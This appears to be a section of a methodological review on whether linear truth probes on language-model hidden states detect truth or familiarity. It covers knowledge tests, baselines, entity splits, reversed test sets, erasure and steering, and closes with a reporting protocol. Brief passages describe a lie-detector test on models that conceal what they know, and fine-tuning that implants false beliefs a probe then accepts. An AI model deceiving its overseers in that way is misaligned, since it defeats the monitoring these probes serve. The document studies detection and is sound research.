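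A fair test should compare scores across rare and common facts as well as within each group. Suppose a probe assigns a score of 0.9 to a common truth, 0.6 to a common falsehood, 0.4 to a rare truth and 0.1 to a rare falsehood. The AUROC is 1.0 within each group, but the rare truth scores below the common falsehood, and a cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies both.

*SpanUQ* (2026) presents a detector that uses the hidden states of Qwen3-14B to estimate how uncertain each short span of a generated biography is, and reports results by the subject's popularity. The AUROC was 0.953 for subjects with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. The drop is small, but the test did not check which facts the model knew, and AUROCs computed separately for each group cannot show whether scores shift between groups. Also, a subject with several thousand views a month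 may not be rare in the training text, and page views are a poor way to rank obscure entities.

### How can we tell whether a model knows a fact?

The simplest check is to ask the same question repeatedly. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question and calculated the share that was right,

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. They counted a fact as encoded if $g$ was above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supplied the preceding passage. To count as known, it had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject.

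The stricter standard would exclude many rare facts that a model has stored but cannot easily recall. The looser standard may include facts that the model worked out from the passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and switching off reasoning.

Another option is to test recognition, which is closer to what a truth probe does because a probe also evaluates a supplied claim. Twelve of the 13 models in the same study were worse at naming a fact's subject than its object, but none had this problem when choosing from four answers. A free-answer test can therefore miss facts that a model would recognize.

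Guessing is a larger problem with multiple choice. A model that chose at random each time would get at least five out of eight answers right for about 3% of facts. But a model may repeat the same guess each time, and then up to a quarter of unknown facts could pass.

Yes-or-no questions show a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

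Language models probably never learned some rare facts. Huang and colleagues examined models' confident errors on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. The first token of the right answer was outside the top 100 predictions in 35% of these errors for Mistral-7B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. But a low rank does not prove that the model never learned the fact.

### Hidden knowledge

Instead of looking at which answer a model produces, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether right answers rank above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ any score that uses information from the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in the correct order:

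$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

$K_q$ is much like an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as zero. A model knows the fact perfectly, relative to that score, if $K_q = 1$.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The right answers were "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the four wrong ones included "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" the highest probability, and ranking the answers by probability put the right answer above the wrong one in only three of the eight right-wrong pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ordered five pairs correctly. A linear probe on the hidden states ordered all eight correctly.

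Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where an internal score, such as a probe's, ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the recorded answer if it was missing. The probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples.

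Hidden knowledge makes it harder to sort facts into known and unknown for a fair test. A researcher who relies on the model's answers would label some facts unknown even though the hidden states contain enough information to identify the right answer. But using a probe to sort the facts would be circular, because any rare fact the probe failed to recognize would count as unknown, and the probe could never fail the test.

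It is better to select facts by testing the model's output. Passing such a test is reasonable evidence that the model has learned a fact, but it may also have learned some of the facts that fail, so this method will leave some learned facts out.

The ranking experiment also offers some indirect evidence about rare facts. The models' most likely answers were right only 21% of the time, and Gekhman and colleagues suspect that many of the questions concern obscure facts. The probe compared answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject's name could not help it. When the candidates always included a right answer, the probe ranked a right answer first for 32% of questions.

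This shows that probes can identify some right answers that the model rarely or never generates. But the study did not count how often the facts occurred in training, and without separate evidence that the model had learned the answers, we cannot say how many of the remaining 68% were failures of the probe. The added answers also came from a database, so their form could sometimes have distinguished them from the sampled ones.

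### What happens when the wording is unfamiliar?

The largest experiment on unfamiliar statements, in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), changes how facts are expressed. It tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families on Azaria and Mitchell's true–false sentences and on TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, with each question paired with a right or wrong answer.

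They then made the text less familiar by adding typos, inserting stray punctuation, translating it into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated sentences and swapped their true and false labels to match.

For each version of a dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden states. A third method, P(True), asked the model whether the statement was correct and used its output. Because they both trained and tested the probes on altered sentences, a failure to transfer from ordinary wording cannot fully explain a fall in AUROC.

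As a stand-in for exposure, they used perplexity. For a text with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. More surprising text has a higher value.

Haller and colleagues checked perplexity as a measure of familiarity against Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo models. They counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurred in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across 12 versions of the true–false dataset, the result correlated with OLMo-7B's perplexity at −0.69. This supports using perplexity to measure how familiar a style of text is, but not to rank individual statements by exposure, because each data point is the average for a whole dataset. Stray punctuation breaks up familiar sequences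 and also raises perplexity, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

With the original wording, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the true–false sentences for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four datasets, the neural-network probe started between 0.75 and 0.98. The AUROC then usually fell as perplexity rose. This table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe, where a more negative number means a steeper fall:

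| Model | True–false sentences | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
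| OLMo-7B (instruct) | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

The direction of these slopes is more informative than their size. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a standardized slope with a single predictor must lie between −1 and 1. Their units are unclear, so we cannot convert them into points of AUROC. The steep slopes for the 70-billion-parameter model may also partly reflect a narrower range of perplexities.

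The results for Gemma do not fit the claim that separation declines in every model and dataset. Seven of the eight slopes for its linear probe round to 0.00, with standard errors of 0.00. These flat slopes are not clear evidence of robustness, because they could also occur if the probes never did better than chance.

Haller and colleagues partly addressed the fairness condition by repeating the MMLU test using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. The AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell at a similar rate, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. Missing knowledge of the original facts therefore does not explain the whole decline. (The −0.53 is much flatter than the −1.76 in the table for the same model and type of probe, so slopes from different analyses may not be comparable.)

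However, the model answered those questions in their original wording. A misspelled name or a sentence broken up by punctuation may prevent it from identifying the subject. The probe would then fail because the model could not connect the sentence to the fact it had learned. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check that the model could still answer the altered questions.

Perplexity also does not explain some of the results. Translation lowered the AUROC more than the other changes, even though it caused no measurable increase in perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two probes. This is consistent with earlier failures on negated sentences, because those probes were trained on sentences without negation.

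More importantly, the experiment varies the familiarity of the wording, not of the fact. "Paris is the capital of France" still states a common fact when it is misspelled, and Brenda Johnston's birthplace is still a rare fact when it is stated in a plain sentence. The results show that probes can depend on familiar wording, but they don't show how a probe would score a rare fact in a standard sentence.

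### Does topic coverage explain the difference?

Haller and colleagues did not find that probes held up best on the MMLU subjects with more familiar text. We would expect that pattern if exposure made hidden states more robust. Electrical engineering had a high perplexity of 19.3 but a slope of only −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80.

The six-token counts show the same pattern. The five topics with the highest counts have an average slope of −1.25, compared with −0.38 for the five with the lowest. The average starting AUROC is 0.70 in both groups, so a low starting point does not explain the flatter slopes.

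These results are evidence against the simple view that more text about a topic makes its truth signal more robust, but they are not strong evidence about individual facts. A few stock phrases can raise a topic's average count even if the training text doesn't state any of the relevant facts more often. The texts in the high-count topics are also more than three times as long on average, so the alterations have more chances to interfere.

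### Are rare facts known less firmly?

Even among facts that a model knows, the rare ones may have less support from related knowledge. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by pairing each of 2,000 facts with about eight related questions. For example, if the fact is that Marcelo Viana was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the related questions might be about other parts of his career.

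Their neighbourhood-consistency score combines the share of correct answers to the main question, $\hat p_0$, with the shares for the $m$ related questions:

$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose a model always answers the main question and two related questions correctly, and answers two other related questions correctly half the time. The score is $(1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)^{1/4} \approx 0.71$. If the model always missed one of the related questions, the score would be 0.

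Xu and colleagues then tested facts that the models had gotten right in all 30 attempts. One test added misleading messages from other AI agents to the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell to 84% on the 35% of facts with the highest consistency scores and to 74% on the 35% with the lowest. For OLMo-2-32B, the figures were 81% and 71%. A model's answers can therefore be less robust for one fact than for another, even if it got both right every time.

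Consistency was lower for less popular facts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median popularity was about 7 for facts with high consistency scores and 4 for those with low scores. But a language model supplied these ratings, and it also rated the low-scoring facts as more difficult. The study did not count how often the model saw each fact in training, and it did not use probes. One would also expect some relationship with popularity, because a model has usually learned less about the other details of an obscure person's life.

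A test of truth probes may therefore need more than repeated correct answers to match rare facts with common ones. A rare fact could score lower because the model knows it less well or because it is less familiar. Matching facts on neighbourhood consistency would help distinguish these explanations, but might also remove the most obscure facts from the test.

### Controlling exposure through training

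Researchers can avoid proxies by teaching a model new facts and deciding how often each one appears. Davidson and colleagues did part of this with 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali" being the cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari". They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, testing each model after every pass through the data.

The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some stages, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. When the researchers changed the answers in the training sentences, the models began generating the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A test of knowledge should therefore check that the model both accepts the right answer and rejects plausible alternatives.

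All 150 facts had appeared equally often at any given stage, so the experiment compares amounts of training, not rare facts with common ones. It also measures only the models' answers. Other controlled experiments include probes but vary something other than frequency. Ravfogel and colleagues sampled all subjects equally often, and Wang and colleagues varied how strongly surnames predicted people's attributes.

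Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied truth probes to claims they had taught a model, most of them false. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as articles and textbooks saying that cakes bake at 450°F, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on this text. A linear probe trained on 200 general-knowledge statements then usually classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

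Training a model on a false claim many times can make a probe accept it, but the experiment does not show what happens after only a few mentions. Prompting also reversed many of the probe's classifications without any additional training, so the number of times a claim appeared in training does not determine its score. However, repeating the claim in a prompt could also make it familiar.

A stricter test checked whether any linear probe could distinguish the false claims from true ones. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that it had not been taught. Including newly taught true facts made it harder for the probes to succeed just by detecting that a claim came from the artificial documents. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but they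 missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The order of training can also leave a detectable signal. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes models that learned about different entities in six successive stages. A linear probe could distinguish entities from the first and last stages with more than 90% accuracy, including entities not used to train the probe.

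This could distort a test of exposure, because frequent facts tend to have appeared more recently. If the $n$ mentions of a fact fall at random points in training, the last one comes on average at

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the way through. That is halfway for a fact with one mention and 99% of the way for a fact with 99. A probe could appear to favour common facts when it was really detecting recent ones.

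An experiment could avoid this by mentioning each invented fact between one and several thousand times, while matching when each was last mentioned. The researchers would then keep only the facts that the model could answer correctly in several phrasings and when presented with plausible alternatives. If a probe trained on other facts still gave lower scores to the rare ones, missing knowledge and recency would be much less likely explanations.

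## Which controls separate truth from familiarity?

Training a model on invented facts at chosen frequencies is expensive, so most researchers have to test probes on existing models. The weakest controls test whether something simpler than truth could explain a probe's score. The strongest controls either use familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths or change the model's hidden state directly.

### Baselines without hidden states

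The easiest control to run is a second classifier that predicts the same labels without using the model's hidden states. Its input might be page views, the number of tokens in a name, or the text of the question. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond that input. A classifier using page views came close to matching the probe on LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations.

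Rare names often split into more tokens, so a probe could be detecting token count rather than familiarity. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, the invented Polish names had about as many tokens as the real ones. Length and token count separated the two groups with an AUROC of at most 0.61, so they cannot explain the probes' AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

A probe can also use a question's wording to predict whether the model's answer will be marked correct, and Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) describe several ways this happens in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in one set correctly but only 40% of the numerical ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the type of question. Another set lists physics as Daniel Bernoulli's only field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, and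 a probe could learn that answers about people's fields are usually marked wrong.

Seo and colleagues measure these shortcuts with the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They divide the information in a hidden state $s$ into a part about the question, $s_Q$, and a part about the model, $s_M$. If $A$ is a performance measure such as AUROC and $\phi$ is a classifier, they assume that

$$A(\phi(s_Q, s_M)) \approx A(\phi(s_Q)) + A(\phi(s_M)).$$

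To estimate the question term, they give each question to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. A new classifier $\phi'$ then learns to predict from the encoder's output $s'$ whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. The encoder is probably too small to store many facts, so the classifier has to rely mostly on properties such as topic and format. Its score is the AQE, and the model's contribution is what remains:

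$$A(\phi(s_M)) \approx A(\phi(s)) - \underbrace{A(\phi'(s'))}_{\text{AQE}}.$$

The AQE's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets. The next table compares the AQE with a neural-network probe on two of them.

| Question set | AQE | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, tested on new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain (descriptions of entities) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
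| Explain, tested on new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Most of the probe's advantage over guessing on ParaRel was therefore available from the question alone. But the assumption that the two parts add is doubtful. Two useless scores each have an AUROC of 0.5, and combining them does not give 1.0. If the two signals are independent within each class and roughly normal with equal spread, a different quantity adds:

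$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{both}})^2 = \Phi^{-1}(A_Q)^2 + \Phi^{-1}(A_M)^2,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For ParaRel, this gives the model's part an AUROC of 0.78 on the original split and 0.69 on new topics. Seo and colleagues interpret the larger difference on new topics as a sign that probes use more information about the model when shortcuts are weaker. This calculation suggests that the signal became weaker instead. The subtraction is still useful as a measure of how much the hidden state adds to the question text.

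The AQE also doesn't control for familiarity. A small encoder may lack information about which names are famous, so a probe that detects only familiarity can outperform it. Seo and colleagues would count that advantage as awareness of the model's own knowledge. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the advantage doesn't show that the probe detects truth.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares each probe with the strongest of four text-based classifiers. These use the question's words, numerical text features, those features plus the topic, or all of these plus the expected difficulty. On 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. The comparison slightly favours the probe because it uses the best of 29 layers.

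On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. About 81% of the Llama probe's advantage over guessing remained when it moved between question sets without retraining. But familiarity could explain part of the 24.9-point margin unless the baselines could detect which subjects were famous.

### Comparing facts with similar exposure

A more direct control sorts the facts into exposure bands and compares only facts in the same band. If band $b$ has $n_b^+$ positive cases, $n_b^-$ negative ones and an AUROC of $A_b$, the overall within-band score is

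$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b^+ n_b^- A_b}{\sum_b n_b^+ n_b^-}.$$

This would reduce the 0.85 from fame alone to exactly 0.5. But popularity still varies somewhat within real bands. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly in the more popular half of a band and 10% in the less popular half, knowing only which half a subject belongs to gives an AUROC of 0.66 within that band. The bands must therefore be narrow, and page views are a poor way to define them for obscure subjects.

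Testing a probe within a narrow familiarity band can leave too little data. When *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 153 obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best baseline. The model had answered only about a third of these questions correctly, and the difference was within the variation between test folds. The test gives no evidence of a correctness signal, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The questions were also classed as obscure because the author expected the model to struggle with them, not because the frequency of the facts had been measured.

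With statement labels, the researcher can match each true sentence to a false one with similar counts for the subject, the object and the pair. The pair count is the hardest to match because few false pairs occur as often as Paris and France, so most of the common truths have to be dropped. The remaining set consists mainly of rarer truths and of falsehoods whose subject and object often appear together, and a probe's score on it may not predict its score on ordinary sentences.

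Gekhman et al. and Servedio et al. compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the subject constant. But the right answer may still be more strongly associated with the subject than the wrong ones are.

Another control tests whether popularity explains the errors that detectors miss. *The Detectability Gap* used popularity to predict which PopQA errors were hard to detect and got an AUROC of 0.41, so popularity does not seem to explain those errors.

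### Does the probe add to popularity?

Regression uses all the data instead of dividing it into bands. The researcher first predicts errors from popularity and topic, then adds the probe's score:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(1+\text{views}) + \gamma_{\text{topic}} + \beta_2\,\text{probe}.$$

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether adding the probe to a statistical model significantly improves its fit. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* applied this test to its familiarity score and found an improvement for Bielik-11B ($p = 0.013$) and Qwen3-14B ($p < 0.001$). The Qwen3 result may rest on very few cases, since more than half of Qwen3's answers were correct for only seven of 240 real entities.

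The paper also tested whether each score could decide when a model should answer. It ranked entities by the score, calculated the error rate for the top entity, the top two and so on, then averaged these rates. On Bielik-11B, the average was 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for popularity. The paper notes that lower is better, so popularity did better by the printed figures, although the text reports that the probe outperformed it. A better result for popularity is compatible with the regression result, because a score can add information to popularity without being the better predictor on its own.

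The Polish probe detects familiarity, not truth, so a truth probe could pass the same test just by detecting familiarity that page views miss.

Suppose a probe detects exposure perfectly and nothing else, and exposure has a correlation of $\rho$ with correctness. If page views have a correlation of $c$ with exposure and no other link to correctness, the probe's correlation with correctness after controlling for page views is

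$$\rho_{\text{remaining}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\rho^2c^2}}.$$

Suppose a truth probe's scores correlate with pretraining exposure at $\rho = 0.5$. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and exposure across their whole sample, so controlling for page views would still leave a correlation of 0.35 between the probe's scores and exposure. Among the rarest entities, where they found a rank correlation of only 0.10, almost the entire 0.5 would remain. A truth probe should therefore have to outperform corpus counts and a separate familiarity probe as well as page views.

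### Keeping entities out of both training and test

If questions about the same person appear in both training and test data, a probe can learn which people the model usually gets wrong. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on ScientistQA, which asks models to choose between two scientists. They used a small neural-network probe on Llama's hidden states, first keeping each person's questions in the same split and then splitting questions at random.

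| ScientistQA questions | No person in both training and test | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama knows the separate facts | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| All questions | 0.626 | 0.808 |

The paper's text gives slightly different values for the first column, 0.730 and 0.646, but the drop is large either way. Tong and colleagues note that the two columns also use different test procedures, so overlap between people may not explain the whole drop. Their own detector removes an influential keyword from the question and tracks how the model's preference changes. Its score fell much less, from 0.917 to 0.908, on the questions whose facts Llama knew.

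Sampling several answers per question creates the same problem. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) considers a random split that puts three quarters of the answers in the training set. With ten answers per question, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944.$$

Splitting by answer instead of by question raised the AUROC of four detectors, in some cases by more than 13 points.

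A split by entity should cover objects as well as subjects. This can be impractical when most of the sentences share the same few countries. Researchers can then split by subject and balance the objects, as Marks and Tegmark did.

Using different entities to train and test a probe does not rule out familiarity, because a general familiarity signal can transfer to new entities as easily as a general truth signal. Brzezinka's probes learned to recognize famous names in one domain and usually worked on different names in another. In the later Polish study, probes trained on questions in one language and tested on new entities in the other kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC for the Bielik models and 74 to 93% for Gemma-4.

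### Test sets where truth and familiarity disagree

A more demanding test reverses the usual relationship between the confound and truth, so that a probe relying on the confound scores below chance. When a model lies on a question with two possible answers, a probe can find the correct one just by detecting the model's answer and choosing the other. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports one such probe that scored 0.985. Training it on honest answers and testing it on cases where the model concealed what it knew reversed the relationship, and its score fell to chance.

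Researchers can adapt the likelihood test by von Klinski and colleagues to familiarity. The test's prompt starts with worked examples that reward wrong answers, then asks a new question, such as whether 11 is a prime number. Von Klinski and colleagues add either the true or the false answer and give the probe the resulting hidden state. They also checked that the examples had reversed the likelihoods, and the model gave the false answer a higher probability in every pair.

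On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on data like Marks and Tegmark's had an AUROC of 0.98 on this test. Its AUROC was only 0.07 on another test, in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. On Gemma 4, a different probe was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's reversed tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when the model played characters with false beliefs. Passing one reversed test therefore rules out only the confound that the test reverses.

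The equivalent test for familiarity would compare true claims about pairs that rarely appear together with false claims about pairs that often do. No published study appears to have done this. Stars could be used for this test, because OLMo-7B could name the constellation for most stars in Merullo and colleagues' data even though the two names rarely appeared together in its training text, which is open. Sirius is in Canis Major, but texts often mention it with Orion because Orion's belt points towards it, so "Sirius is in Orion" could be one of the false claims.

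| | Familiar pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sirius is in Canis Major | Alrescha is in Pisces |
| False | Sirius is in Orion | Alrescha is in Lyra |

The experiment would have five steps:

1. Count each star, each constellation and each pair in the model's training text.
2. Keep only stars whose constellation the model names correctly in several phrasings and chooses over plausible alternatives. This applies to Sirius as well, since a probe may accept Orion if the model has not learned the right answer.
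3. Match the sentences on wording and, as far as possible, on token count and how reliably the model answers.
4. Check that each familiar falsehood has a higher pair count than the rare truth it is compared with, and that a separate familiarity probe also scores its subject higher.
5. Apply a truth probe trained on other facts, without retraining it.

If the probe detects truth, the AUROC for rare truths against familiar falsehoods should be close to 1. If it detects familiarity, it should be close to 0. The other two cells show how much each matters when the probe detects a mixture. Let $m$ be the average score in a cell, with T and F for true and false and C and R for common and rare:

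$$\text{truth effect} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{TC}-m_{FC})+(m_{TR}-m_{FR})\big],$$
$$\text{exposure effect} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{TC}-m_{TR})+(m_{FC}-m_{FR})\big].$$

In the earlier example, the probe scored a common truth at 0.9, a common falsehood at 0.6, a rare truth at 0.4 and a rare falsehood at 0.1. The truth effect is 0.3 and the exposure effect is 0.5, so the probe would fail the reversed test.

The hidden states could contain a truth signal even if the probe failed the test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained where truth always coincides with another variable, and recommends reporting the original probe beside a retrained one. Researchers could train a second probe on all four cells and test it on new stars. If it succeeded, the first probe would have missed an existing signal. They should not train the second probe only on rare truths and familiar falsehoods,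 because it could then learn to classify unfamiliar pairs as true.

Even the full test has limits, because a rare fact may also score lower if the model learned it less well or if it last appeared earlier in training.

### Removing the familiarity direction

A researcher can also control for familiarity by changing the hidden states instead of the test sentences. Linear concept erasure removes the information that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, such as whether a name is familiar. If a truth probe works just as well afterwards, it did not depend on that information.

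*LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method that does this while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For a hidden state $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the edited state is

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu).$$

The matrices apply from right to left. $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part related to the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. The edited states have zero covariance with the concept label, and no linear classifier trained on them can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores them.

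For a label with two values, such as familiar and unfamiliar, this removes at most one direction. Another version works directly with a known label $z$, which could be the logarithm of an exposure count:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}(z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

This is what remains of the hidden state after a linear regression on exposure. It requires a count for every test sentence.

A simpler approach subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along the difference of means. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to LEACE if the hidden states have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions, so the simple method can leave familiarity detectable.

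Erasure can also remove information about truth. Suppose a model represents truth as $t$ and familiarity as $f$, each equal to +1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the data used to fit the eraser. Removing everything correlated with familiarity leaves $t - 0.8f$:

| Statement | Share of data | Truth value before | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar truth | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
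| Familiar falsehood | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Unfamiliar falsehood | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The model represented truth perfectly before the edit. Familiar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods together make up 90% of the data, and the edit shrank the gap between them from 2 to 0.4. Noise could easily hide a gap that small, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe had relied on familiarity. If truth and familiarity were perfectly correlated, erasing one would erase the other completely.

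The example also shows that information about familiarity can remain after erasure. Among true statements, the edited value is 0.2 for familiar names and 1.8 for unfamiliar ones, even though its overall covariance with familiarity is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. It also notes that equal group averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC depends on rankings.

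The best solution is to fit the eraser on equal numbers of statements from all four groups, so that truth and familiarity are uncorrelated. In the example, this would leave $t$ unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also analyses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that removes a concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and a task label. If that label is truth, SPLINCE preserves truth information by design, so a probe's success afterwards is weaker evidence that truth and familiarity were separate signals.

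Models may also represent familiarity along several directions or in a non-linear way. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares three directions that all made the model start its answers like refusals. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees. If familiarity is similar, removing one direction could leave much of the signal in place. After removing a direction, researchers should train a new familiarity probe to check what remains, and compare the effect on truth scores with that of removing a random direction.

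### Steering towards familiarity

Steering tests the same dependence by adding familiarity instead of removing it. The researcher adds $\alpha d$, a scaled familiarity direction, to the hidden state of the name and checks whether the truth score changes. The probe must read a later layer, because editing the state it reads would change a linear score by exactly $\alpha\,\theta^\top d$, which the researcher could calculate without running the model.

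If steering the model towards familiarity raises the probe's scores for true and false claims by a similar amount, familiarity is probably biasing the probe. If it raises scores for true claims and lowers them for false ones, another explanation is more likely. For example, the steering could be helping the model check claims it has learned, since steering Gemma 2 towards familiarity made it attend more to a name when retrieving facts.

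The steering experiments on familiarity described so far measured refusals, attention or answers, not truth scores. The closest evidence comes from Gemma-4-12B, where *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that the familiarity and refusal directions were nearly at right angles (cosine −0.14), yet steering along the familiarity direction controlled refusals completely. So even if a familiarity direction and a truth direction overlap only slightly, familiarity could still affect a truth score.

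Steering edits should stay within the range that hidden states normally cover. In Qwen3-1.7B, random vectors shorter than the hidden state had no clear effect, but one longer random vector stopped some refusals. Every steering result therefore needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

### A minimal reporting protocol

Few studies can run every control, but these details would let readers judge how much of a probe's score familiarity might explain:

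1. **Labels and position.** State whether the labels describe sentences or the model's own answers, and which token and layer the probe reads. Choose the layer on data that plays no part in the final test.
2. **Exposure.** Report counts for the subject, the object and the pair if the training text is open. Otherwise, name the proxy and avoid using it to rank obscure entities.
3. **Splits.** Keep all questions about an entity, and all answers to a question, on the same side of the split.
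4. **Baselines.** Report the AUROC of exposure alone, token count alone, the question text and a separate familiarity probe. Give the truth probe's margin over the strongest one and over all of them combined.
5. **Uncertainty.** Calculate confidence intervals by resampling entities, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. *PARALLAX* flags any detector within 0.05 AUROC of its text-only baseline, which is a useful minimum.
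6. **Exposure groups.** Report the AUROC within each exposure band, as well as average scores for common truths, common falsehoods, rare truths and rare falsehoods. Use the same cut-off for all four groups.
7. **Reversed test.** Compare rare truths with familiar falsehoods, using only facts the model has been shown to know. Report how many facts passed that check and confirm that the falsehoods really are more familiar.
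8. **Interventions.** If the study uses erasure or steering, report the correlation between truth and familiarity in the data used to find the direction, how well a new probe can still detect familiarity afterwards, and the results for random directions.
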